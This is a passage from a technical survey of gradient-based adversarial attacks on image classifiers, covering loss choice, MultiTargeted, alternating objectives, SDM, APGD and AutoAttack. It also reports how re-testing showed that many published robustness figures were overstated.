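Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel classifier from the first section by 200 leaves every label unchanged, and the boundary is still an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2 from the original picture. But the logit gap at that picture grows from 0.6 to 120, and the probability of the wrong class falls to about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero.

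The cross-entropy gradient is then zero as well, so its sign is zero and PGD never leaves the original input. The evaluator records the input as robust at every ε, although any ε above 0.2 allows a misclassification. The margin loss has a gradient of (400, −200), whose sign is still (+1, −1), so PGD takes the same steps as before. Random starting points only partly help cross-entropy, because at ε = 0.3 only roughly four in ten lie close enough to the boundary to have a nonzero gradient.

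Croce and Hein demonstrated this failure on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images at ε = 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the same attack's robustness estimate much more accurate.

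They also attacked the network on the whole test set with six versions of PGD, which differed in step size and in whether they used momentum. Each had 100 steps and five restarts:

| Loss | Lowest robust accuracy | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.94% | 78.94% |
| Margin loss | 40.21% | 42.30% |
| DLR | 44.45% | 57.45% |

The network labels 81.30% of unchanged pictures correctly, so with cross-entropy it looks almost perfectly robust, whatever the step size, although its designers had claimed only 43.17% robust accuracy. Changing only the loss lowers the measured robust accuracy by nearly 39 points.

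DLR isn't affected by the scale of the logits, yet it did worse than the margin loss here. Judging from the gradient formula, one possible reason is that the true-class logit is far above a cluster of similar rival logits. On other networks, the margin loss fails more seriously than DLR, as Croce and Hein found when they compared all three losses on 43 models.

### Different losses miss different errors

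Arithmetic is not the only problem. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, a preprint from May 2026, give a real case like the invented one in the first section, where cross-entropy was higher for a correctly classified picture than for a misclassified one. Both candidates are versions of the same picture, within 8/255 of it:

| | True-class probability | Highest wrong-class probability | Cross-entropy | Label |
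|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Right |
| Second candidate | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Wrong |

Liu and colleagues call a picture like the first candidate a "high-loss non-adversarial example". On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, they found 190 test pictures on which PGD with cross-entropy failed but the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a form of the margin loss, succeeded. PGD's failed attempts had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than the successful ones.

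The margin loss also misses some errors. On a ResNet-34, both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of pictures, PGD alone on a further 1.84% and Carlini-Wagner alone on a further 1.57%. Counting an error found by either attack gives a robust accuracy of 41.88%, compared with 43.45% for PGD and 43.72% for Carlini-Wagner. An evaluator who saw only the separate figures might conclude that the loss hardly matters. The two attacks differ in more than their loss, so the loss may not explain all of the differences in their results.

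### How MultiTargeted works

MultiTargeted, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the margin loss with a separate loss for each wrong class t:

L_t = z_t − z_y.

The attack runs as follows.

1. List all the classes except the true one.
2. Take the first class on the list as the target, and start from a random point in the allowed set.
3. Take K gradient steps that raise L_t, projecting after each step.
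4. Check the label after each step. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't the target.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from new starting points, Nᵢ times in all, then move to the next class.

With C classes, this takes up to K × Nᵢ × (C − 1) gradients per image. Ordinary PGD could use the same number on restarts with a single loss, so the question is whether splitting them among several losses finds more errors.

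### A case where one loss needs luck

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a linear classifier that has one input value and three classes. To put numbers on it, let ε = 1, let class 0 be the true class, and let a change δ to the input produce the logit differences

z₁ − z₀ = −0.6 + 0.4δ,

z₂ − z₀ = −0.6 − 0.8δ.

Class 1 can't win within the limit, since its difference is still −0.2 at δ = 1. Class 2 wins once δ is below −0.75, and at δ = −1 its difference is 0.2.

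The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. If PGD starts to the right of zero and takes small steps, it climbs to δ = 1 and stops there, where the label is still correct. If it starts to the left, it climbs to δ = −1 and finds the error. A uniformly random start succeeds half the time, so at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

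MultiTargeted aims one restart at each wrong class. The run aimed at class 1 may fail, but the run aimed at class 2 has a linear objective and reaches δ = −1 from any starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

Cross-entropy does better than the margin loss in this case because its gradient depends on both slopes, and the slope towards class 2 is steeper. It leads the search to the left from any start below δ = 0.58, which is 79% of starting points, so two restarts succeed 96% of the time. If all logits are ten times as large, the turning point moves to 0.058 and the success rates drop to 53% for one start and 78% for two. The scale of the logits therefore matters even though nothing underflows.

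Gowal and colleagues drew a more extreme case in which two restarts with the margin loss succeed only 25% of the time. Each start then has a 13% chance of success, and an evaluator would need about 32 restarts for a 99% chance of at least one success.

They then generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Among those for which an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one in 96.16% of cases and MultiTargeted found one in all of them. PGD always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. A robust classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so relying on a single loss should weaken the attack most on robust models, which are the ones evaluators most want to test.

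### What the theorem requires

Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted finds the best possible attack under these conditions:

- The allowed set is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed pictures stays inside the set. The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits satisfy this, but a limit on the number of changed pixels does not.
- The logits are linear functions of the picture throughout the allowed set. They may be nonlinear elsewhere.
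- The attack makes at least one run for each wrong class, or C − 1 in all.

Under the first two conditions, each difference z_t − z_y is a linear function on a convex set. Such a function has no local maximum below its global one, so the starting point doesn't matter. The largest of the C − 1 maxima is also the highest margin loss anywhere in the allowed set, because the order of two maximizations makes no difference:

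max_x′ max_t (z_t − z_y) = max_t max_x′ (z_t − z_y).

If that value is not positive, no adversarial example exists. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee even on a linear model, because its two usual losses are convex there, and a convex function can have a separate local maximum at each corner of the allowed set.

The proof also assumes that every run reaches its maximum, which depends on the step count and step size. The two-pixel classifier has only one wrong class, so MultiTargeted and ordinary PGD use the same loss on it. At ε = 0.3, both attacks fail to find the error when they take three steps of 0.05 from the original picture, although all three stated conditions hold.

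A deep network is not exactly linear, so Gowal and colleagues consider the set of logit vectors that the allowed images can produce. They argue that MultiTargeted keeps its advantage if this set is convex. But convexity alone doesn't rule out bad local maxima. With two classes and one input value, for example, the logit difference might rise to a low peak, fall, and then rise to a higher one. The outputs still fill an interval, which is convex, yet a run that starts beside the low peak stops there.

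When the set of reachable outputs is not convex, either the margin loss or MultiTargeted can be the better attack. Gowal and colleagues show this with two small examples, each using a linear model with two input values and three classes. They make the set of outputs non-convex by making the set of allowed inputs non-convex. In one example, the margin loss reaches the worst-case input from a larger share of starting points than MultiTargeted does. In the other, where the original input is shifted slightly, MultiTargeted reaches it from the larger share.

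### The settings that remain

MultiTargeted removes the choice of a single loss, but the evaluator still has to set the following:

- the perturbation budget ε
- the number of steps K
- the number of restarts for each target class
- the optimizer and its step sizes
- the number of target classes

Gowal and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, which scales each pixel value's step by running averages of its past gradients. The step size starts at 0.1, then falls to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 after three quarters. At ε = 8/255, a step of 0.1 is about three times the perturbation budget, so a single step in the first half of the run can cross the whole allowed set. At the MNIST budget of 0.3, the same step is only a third of ε.

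Targeting every wrong class is practical when there are only ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000, one run of 200 steps for each wrong class takes 199,800 gradients per image, and 20 restarts for each take almost four million. Gowal and colleagues therefore target only the T wrong classes with the highest logits. With T = 2 and 20 restarts for each class, the attack takes 8,000 gradients per image.

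This cut removes the theorem's guarantee, because the only reachable class may be one the attack skips. In the extreme one-dimensional case, class 1 ranks above class 2 at the original input, so an attack with T = 1 would target only class 1 and never find the error.

With the same amount of computation, two targets were enough for MultiTargeted to beat tuned PGD on all three ImageNet models that Gowal and colleagues tested at ε = 16/255. On CIFAR-10, two targets were enough for a clear lead on three of four models, and further restarts barely improved PGD.

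The choice of loss also changed the comparison between two of the ImageNet models, a standard ResNet-152 and a version with extra blocks meant to remove noise from the network's internal values. The denoising version appeared more robust under PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising version leaves fewer wrong classes that an attack can reach, the situation in which a single loss does worst.

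### Equal-cost results on the Mądry models

The most detailed comparison uses the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues published. For each network, Gowal and colleagues gave tuned PGD and MultiTargeted the same number of gradients per picture. PGD had one loss and nine times as many restarts for it:

| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients per picture, each attack | 1,800,000 | 180,000 |
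| Tuned PGD | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 88.43% | 44.05% |
| Both kinds of loss in turn (11% more gradients) | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| Any of the three attacks | 88.18% | 44.03% |

MultiTargeted is stronger than PGD by 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and weaker by 0.22 on MNIST, or about 46 and 22 images in a test set of 10,000. The comparison slightly favors PGD, because Gowal and colleagues chose PGD's optimizer, step size and loss by grid search but used one fixed setting for MultiTargeted.

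They attribute the difference to how linear each network is near the test images. For ten test images, they computed the gradients of all the logits at 100 random points in the allowed set around each image, then counted the directions needed to describe those gradients. The CIFAR-10 models needed only a few, so they are close to the theorem's conditions. The MNIST network needed many more. Its losses probably have many local maxima, which makes extra restarts more useful than extra losses.

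A further test supports this explanation. Gowal and colleagues trained a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly, and MultiTargeted did better on it with the same amount of computation. They add that MultiTargeted can match PGD on the less linear networks with more restarts per class. But the evidence comes from only a handful of models, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks differ in more than linearity.

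Tuning the other settings can matter more than choosing between these attacks. On MNIST, the public leaderboard listed 89.62% for PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts. Gowal and colleagues used the same numbers of steps and restarts with a better optimizer, step size and loss, and measured 89.03%. This 0.59-point improvement is larger than either difference between PGD and MultiTargeted. Over a year of testing, they found that the common recipe of cross-entropy, sign steps and a fixed step size near ε/10 was never the best for any model.

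### Changing the loss during a run

MultiTargeted starts from a new point for each loss, discarding the progress made with the previous one. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) instead switches losses partway through a single run. It divides the steps into equal stages, each starting from the image the last one produced.

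They tested this on 25 models from RobustBench at the customary ℓ∞ budgets. (One exception had an ε of 0.031.) Every attack took 100 steps of size ε/4 from the original picture, without restarts. The robust accuracies of five of the models, under RobustBench's own labels, were:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Cross-entropy, then margin loss | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
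| CIFAR-10, Engstrom2019Robustness | 52.24% | 52.59% | 53.55% | 50.29% | 50.22% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang2020Geometry | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.59% | 59.78% | 59.69% |
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli2021Towards_RN18 | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.97% | 51.45% | 51.43% |
| CIFAR-100, Hendrycks2019Using | 33.17% | 30.84% | 32.34% | 29.43% | 29.43% |
| ImageNet, Engstrom2019Robustness | 32.64% | 32.64% | 33.16% | 30.00% | 29.94% |

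Cross-entropy is the best single loss for the first model and the worst for the second, by more than six points. An evaluator can't know this in advance. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses beat the single losses on all 25 models. The average gains over the better loss of each pair were:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, then margin loss | Cross-entropy, then DLR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.05 points | 1.39 points |
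| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 points | 1.19 points |
| ImageNet | 2.08 points | 2.29 points |

The larger gains with DLR partly reflect a weaker starting point, since the final accuracies in the two columns are nearly identical. Switching between the margin loss and DLR gained almost nothing, presumably because the two are similar. Using all three losses was slightly better on average than using two, but not on every model.

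Most of the benefit comes from using two losses. Antoniou and colleagues ran 50 steps with cross-entropy and 50 with the margin loss, both from the original image, and counted the attack as successful if either run caused an error. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, this was 0.77 points better on average than 100 steps with the better single loss. Starting the second run where the first ended, instead of from the original image, added another 0.28 points. A weighted sum of the two losses did worse than both methods on every model.

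Starting with cross-entropy worked better than ending with it on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, although either order beat a single loss. The one-dimensional example shows why the order can matter. From a start at δ = 0.3, a search using cross-entropy moves left and finds the error. A search using the margin loss moves right to δ = 1, past the turning point at 0.58, and stays stuck there even after switching to cross-entropy.

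Two attacks from 2020 already changed their loss during a run, for other reasons. GAMA-PGD adds a term to the margin loss that rewards any change in the network's output, and reduces that term to zero over the first quarter of the steps. The MD attack uses only one of the margin loss's two logits for the first half of a run, then both. When Antoniou and colleagues gave their three-loss attack the same step-size schedules as these attacks, it matched or beat GAMA-PGD on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and beat MD on 13. Most differences were below 0.3 points. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that switching losses may itself explain much of the two older attacks' success, but they didn't isolate its effect in either attack.

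Instead of choosing one loss, the evaluator now has to choose which losses to use, their order and the length of each stage, but a poor choice seems to affect the result less. On the Engstrom CIFAR-10 model, for example, the four ways of combining cross-entropy with another loss differ by less than one point, and all of them beat every loss used alone.

### SDM: a sequence of losses built from probabilities

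SDM (*sequential difference maximization*) takes this approach further. Liu and colleagues define its objective as

P_τ − P_y,

where P_y is the probability of the true class and P_τ is the highest probability of any wrong class. This is the margin loss computed from probabilities instead of logits.

Liu and colleagues argue that maximizing the difference directly tends to trap the search in local maxima, so SDM approaches it in stages. The first stage only lowers P_y. While the label is still right, each later stage n maximizes

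(P_τ − P_y) / (P_τ − P₍ₙ₎),

where P₍ₙ₎ is the nth-highest probability and a tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero. In the second stage, P₍₂₎ is P_τ itself, so the denominator is just that constant and the stage maximizes the plain difference. In the third stage, the formula resembles DLR with probabilities in place of logits. It rewards lowering the third-ranked class as well as closing the gap, and later stages do the same to lower-ranked classes. After the last stage, the attack begins another cycle from the picture it has reached.

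Every stage of SDM depends on probabilities, so SDM isn't protected against the rescaling problem. When the two-pixel classifier's logits are multiplied by 200, the stored probabilities are exactly 1 and 0, and their gradients are zero in every stage.

SDM also has more presets than PGD. Besides ε and a fixed step size, the evaluator chooses the number of cycles, stages per cycle and steps per stage. Liu and colleagues recommend a combination for each total number of steps, such as two cycles of five ten-step stages for 100 steps. The choice matters most in short runs. With ten steps in total, five stages of two steps had an average success rate 3.4 percentage points higher than two stages of five. With 20 or 50 steps, the combinations they tried differed by about 0.2 points or less. They call these settings the method's main limitation because they found them by experiment, and a new architecture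 or dataset may need different ones.

Their main tests used 500 steps at ε = 8/255. The table converts their success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 to robust accuracy. Each row is a different variant of adversarial training:

| Training method | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | APGD | SDM | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT (standard adversarial training) | 43.45% | 43.72% | 42.72% | 41.21% | 41.30% | 40.98% |
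| MART | 51.53% | 46.30% | 50.63% | 45.57% | 44.90% | 44.65% |
| HAT | 53.09% | 49.37% | 52.34% | 47.08% | 46.76% | 46.22% |
| LOAT | 54.90% | 50.72% | 54.04% | 48.96% | 48.61% | 48.20% |

SDM's average is 5.0 points lower than PGD's. But Carlini-Wagner's average is also 3.2 points lower than PGD's, so much of the improvement may come from replacing cross-entropy with another loss. SDM's own contribution is clearest on the VAT model, where Carlini-Wagner does no better than PGD.

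AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than SDM alone. Across these four CIFAR-10 models and four CIFAR-100 models, SDM's success rate was on average 0.25 points lower than AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. SDM did better on the two VAT models and worse on the other six. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the success rate by 0.41 points. On Swin-L, an ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 29.69% under SDM and 29.48% under AutoAttack, but SDM took about three hours on one graphics processor and AutoAttack took 112.

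SDM's advantage also depends on ε. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, SDM lowers the VAT model's robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than APGD at 8/255 and by 0.4 points more at 12/255. APGD is the stronger attack at 16/255, where it leaves robust accuracy at 7.07% against SDM's 7.37%, and at 20/255 and 24/255. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe SDM as the strongest of the single attacks at every perturbation size.

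## Attacks that adjust their own step size, and what re-testing found

SDM, like most of the attacks described so far, needs a step size or a schedule of step sizes before the run begins. In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced APGD (*Auto-PGD*), which starts with very long steps and shortens them when the loss stops rising quickly enough. They combined it with two existing attacks to form AutoAttack, then re-tested dozens of published defences. Almost every defence was less robust than its paper had reported, though a badly chosen step size was only one of several reasons.

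### How APGD works

Croce and Hein criticized ordinary PGD for keeping its step size fixed, behaving the same way whether it has 20 steps or 1,000, and not adjusting when the loss stops improving. APGD starts with long steps to explore the whole allowed set, then takes shorter ones to increase the loss from the best point it has found.

The evaluator supplies a loss, a perturbation budget ε and a number of steps N. The attack then runs as follows.

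1. Set the step size η to 2ε and take one ordinary PGD step. Remember whichever picture has the higher loss, the starting one or the new one.
2. At every later step, compute the point z that a PGD step of size η would reach.
3. Go three-quarters of the way to z, add a quarter of the previous move, and project.
4. If the new picture has the highest loss so far, remember it as the best.
5. At certain steps, called *checkpoints*, decide whether to halve η. After halving it, return to the best picture and continue from there.
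6. Stop after N steps.

For an ℓ∞ limit, steps 2 and 3 are

z = Proj( x_k + η · sign ∇L(x_k, y) ),

x_{k+1} = Proj( x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}) ).

For an ℓ2 limit, the attack uses the gradient divided by its length instead of the sign.

Under ℓ∞, each pixel value has a range 2ε wide, so a first step of 2ε can reach either end from any starting point. On the two-pixel classifier with ε = 0.3, that step always lands on the corner (0.3, −0.3), where the classifier's label is wrong. Repeated steps of this size would normally move each value from one end of its range to the other. The momentum in step 3 shortens these moves. If a pixel value has stayed at +ε and its gradient changes sign, it moves to −ε/2 instead of −ε.

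The checkpoints come at fixed fractions of the run:

p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22, p_{j+1} = p_j + max( p_j − p_{j−1} − 0.03, 0.06 ).

Multiplying these fractions by N and rounding up gives the step numbers. In a 100-step run, the first interval is 22 steps, and each later one is three steps shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of six. The checkpoints are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

At each checkpoint, APGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

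- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint.
- The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The attack keeps its initial step size at step 22 only if it raised the loss in at least 17 of the first 22 steps. At step 41, it must have raised the loss in at least 15 of the last 19. The other condition detects cycles. If the loss rises for four steps, falls back on the fifth and repeats, it rises 80% of the time without beating its best value. A run that halves the step size η at all eight checkpoints ends with a step size of ε/128, which is a sixteenth of one brightness level when ε is 8/255.

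The schedule depends on the total number of steps, N. A 25-step run reaches its first checkpoint at step 6, and a 1,000-step run reaches it at step 220, so stopping the long run early doesn't reproduce the short one. The same is true of MI-FGSM.

### The comparison with fixed step sizes

Croce and Hein first compared APGD with PGD on four robust networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images for each. PGD had the same momentum as APGD and ran for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes: 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. At every step size, PGD's loss levelled off below the value that APGD reached. APGD also gave lower robust accuracy than PGD in nearly every case, with step counts from 25 to 1,000. With more steps, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the attack explored for longer.

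A larger comparison covered 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. Each attack had 100 steps and five restarts. PGD came in six versions, with and without momentum and with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. The version that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy was PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4. The averages over all 43 models were:

| Loss | Best PGD version | APGD | Difference (points) |
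|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 0.84 |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% | 0.96 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 1.94 |

On average, the loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Adapting the step size lowered the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered it by about 4.4 points for PGD and by 4.5 to 5.5 points for APGD.

Changing the loss has little effect on most models, but a few produce much of the 5.5-point difference between APGD's averages with cross-entropy and DLR. On a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, APGD leaves a robust accuracy of 85.58% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. This network alone accounts for about 2 of the 5.5 points. On at least 11 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models compared at ε = 8/255, APGD was stronger with cross-entropy than with DLR.

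The step size can also matter far more on one model than it does on average. The table gives results for PGD without momentum on three CIFAR-10 networks, which it lists by the people who published them:

| Network | Loss | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Cross-entropy | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | 43.30% |
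| Wang and Zhang | DLR | 54.84% | 49.01% | 35.15% | 36.58% |

The longest step is the worst choice for the Shafahi network, by more than three points, but the best for the Wang and Zhang network, by almost 14. An evaluator who used one fixed step size for both would overestimate the robustness of at least one of them. APGD does better than every fixed size on the first two networks and comes within 1.5 points of the best fixed size on the third.

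APGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It did worse mainly on models where PGD worked best with a step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that these models' defences distort the loss so badly that following it closely doesn't help, and that PGD with such large steps works as a partly informed random search.

They also compared the best result from each loss on each model. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so they chose DLR for AutoAttack. On six models trained for ℓ2 perturbations, the choice of loss made hardly any difference.

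### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order and counts an error found by any of them:

| Part | What it searches for | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any error within ε | 100 steps, no restarts |
| APGD with targeted DLR | An error within ε, aiming at one wrong class at a time | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB | The smallest perturbation, aiming at one wrong class at a time | 9 target classes, 100 steps each |
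| Square Attack | Any error within ε, without using gradients | One run of 5,000 queries |

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) treats the boundary between the true class and the target class as flat at each step and moves towards it. Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using only the classifier's scores. Croce and Hein included both because a different kind of attack may succeed where APGD fails.

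For a target class t, the targeted version of DLR is

−(z_y − z_t) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 ).

The denominator includes the fourth-highest logit because, with the third-highest alone, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the model classified the input correctly and the target class ranked third. The attack would then have no gradient to follow. The targeted loss therefore needs at least four classes.

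The attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes. On ImageNet they are nine of the 999 wrong classes, so AutoAttack can skip the only one reachable within the perturbation budget, as MultiTargeted can when it limits its targets.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD with the DLR loss gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 tests, by as much as 12.48 points. The targeted attack also took more steps, with 900 across nine targets compared with 500 across five restarts. On most of the MNIST networks, targeting made the attack slightly weaker. This is consistent with the finding by Gowal and colleagues that extra restarts helped more than extra losses on an MNIST network. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, gave the lowest robust accuracy or tied for it on all nine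 MNIST networks.

AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries on a picture that survives all of its attacks, but very few on one that fails early. It therefore needs more computation for more robust models. Scionis and colleagues measured 183 queries per picture on a CIFAR-10 model with no ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255, and 6,691 on one with 67.8% robust accuracy.

### What "parameter-free" means

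Croce and Hein call AutoAttack parameter-free because the user doesn't have to tune it. They chose its settings in advance for every model, including the nine targets, the 5,000 queries, and APGD's initial step of 2ε, momentum weight of 0.75, 75% threshold and the constants that place its checkpoints. The user still has to specify the perturbation budget.

Croce and Hein write that APGD's internal constants could be adjusted, but that fixing them leaves the number of steps as the only free variable. AutoAttack sets that number to 100. APGD needs the number of steps in advance to place its first checkpoint, which some later accounts overlook. Liu and colleagues, for example, write that APGD removes the need to preset both the step size and the number of iterations, but it removes only the need to preset the step size.

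Fixed settings make results comparable. Two labs that run AutoAttack on the same model at the same ε should get nearly the same figure, and neither can weaken the attack by choosing a poor step size. But this works only if everyone keeps the settings, and some people change them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports AutoAttack results with 40 steps instead of 100, without FAB, and on a quarter of the CIFAR test images, to save computation. The paper's justification is that the attack usually succeeds on vulnerable images within a few steps, that more steps barely help against the others, and that FAB was much weaker than AutoAttack's other parts on the models tested.

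The 2020 results give some support for leaving out FAB, which was the strongest single attack on only five of 49 models. Cutting the number of steps has a less obvious effect because it also moves APGD's checkpoints, the first from step 22 to step 9. Using a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 2,500 images, adds a sampling error of about one percentage point when robust accuracy is near 50%. The paper used the same evaluation for all its models, so their results are comparable with one another but less so with RobustBench entries.

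AutoAttack's designers also had to change the standard settings for classifiers with a random component. Single gradients are noisy in these classifiers, so for some of them the designers averaged 20 gradients at each step. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo the error. APGD with cross-entropy was the strongest of the remaining attacks in all nine tests, probably because lowering the classifier's confidence in the true class makes an error more likely to persist despite the randomness.

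### The re-test of 49 models

The main test of AutoAttack covered 49 models without random components, all from recent papers on defences. Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

The one exception was a CIFAR-10 model with a published figure of 52.81%, against 52.84% under AutoAttack. The published figure came from a PGD variant with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps per image. Careful evaluation with a hand-designed attack could therefore match AutoAttack, but with much more computation.

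These seven models show how differently the parts can behave:

| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
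| CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The Pang network labels 93.52% of unchanged images correctly, and 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy. With the same ε and step-size rule, APGD with targeted DLR reduces its accuracy to zero. Targeting explains very little of this difference, since untargeted DLR already reduced accuracy to 0.49% in the 43-model comparison. An evaluator who ran only APGD with cross-entropy would have reported this network as the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the test.

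### Why presets don't explain every gap

AutoAttack differed from the original evaluations in several ways at once, so the re-test does not isolate how much badly chosen settings inflate robustness figures. The separate results for AutoAttack's parts suggest different causes for different models.

For six of the 13 models with gaps above 10 points, including the Wang and Zhang and the Zhang and Xu networks, APGD with cross-entropy comes within four points of the published figure, so making the step size automatic changed little. Switching to targeted DLR then lowers the estimate by 14 to 40 points. The loss and the choice of targets are both presets, so these gaps do seem to result from poor settings.

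On five other models, including the Mustafa and Taghanaki networks, APGD with cross-entropy already gives an estimate well below the published figure. A poor step size may partly explain the gap. On the Mustafa network, increasing PGD's step size from ε/10 to 2ε without changing the loss lowered its estimate from 17.04% to 4.39%. But the published evaluations may also have used fewer steps or weaker attacks.

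No setting of an ordinary gradient attack would have been enough for the Xiao network. Its output jumps as the input changes, so the gradient at one picture is a poor guide to the pictures around it. FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made on unchanged pictures. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did far better than the other parts of AutoAttack, but the preset limit of 5,000 queries was still too low for this network. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy was 8.0% on 500 pictures, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack on the full test set.

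Some of the gaps may have causes other than the attacks. Several papers had measured robustness on only part of the test set. Croce and Hein had no copy of three of the 49 original networks, so they trained new ones from the published code. The largest gap, 64.25 points on the Taghanaki network, comes from one of these retrained copies, which may not behave exactly like the original.

### Criticism of AutoAttack as a fixed standard

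Some researchers doubt that any fixed set of attacks can be enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences. The original evaluations of these defences had already included *adaptive* attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks.

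Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and don't call it the strongest possible attack. In RobustBench, which ranks models by AutoAttack, Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that have random components, or that solve an optimization problem for every input. For the remaining models, their software warns when an AutoAttack result may be unreliable, and they invite others to submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

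Adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the top three models on an early version of the leaderboard by only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06 points. This is good evidence that AutoAttack was adequate for those networks, which are the kind of adversarially trained models it handles best. The result is less informative about new defences that defeat AutoAttack's four component attacks, whether by accident or by design. Croce and colleagues give this kind of over-adaptation as a reason for accepting adaptive attacks, and they promise to replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it with a similar amount of computation.

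Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object instead to the perturbation size. They argue that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically large because a simple program can spot them. Their detector breaks each picture into its spatial frequencies and uses a standard classifier, a random forest, to decide whether someone has tampered with it. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they counted how often each attack fooled the network and how often it also escaped the detector:

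| Attack | Fooled the network | Also escaped the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 42.67% |

AutoAttack was easier to detect on larger images. On versions of ImageNet, 11% of its perturbed images went undetected at 32 by 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 by 64, while DeepFool's rate only fell from 53% to 48.33%. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small CIFAR-10 images may not apply to practical systems.

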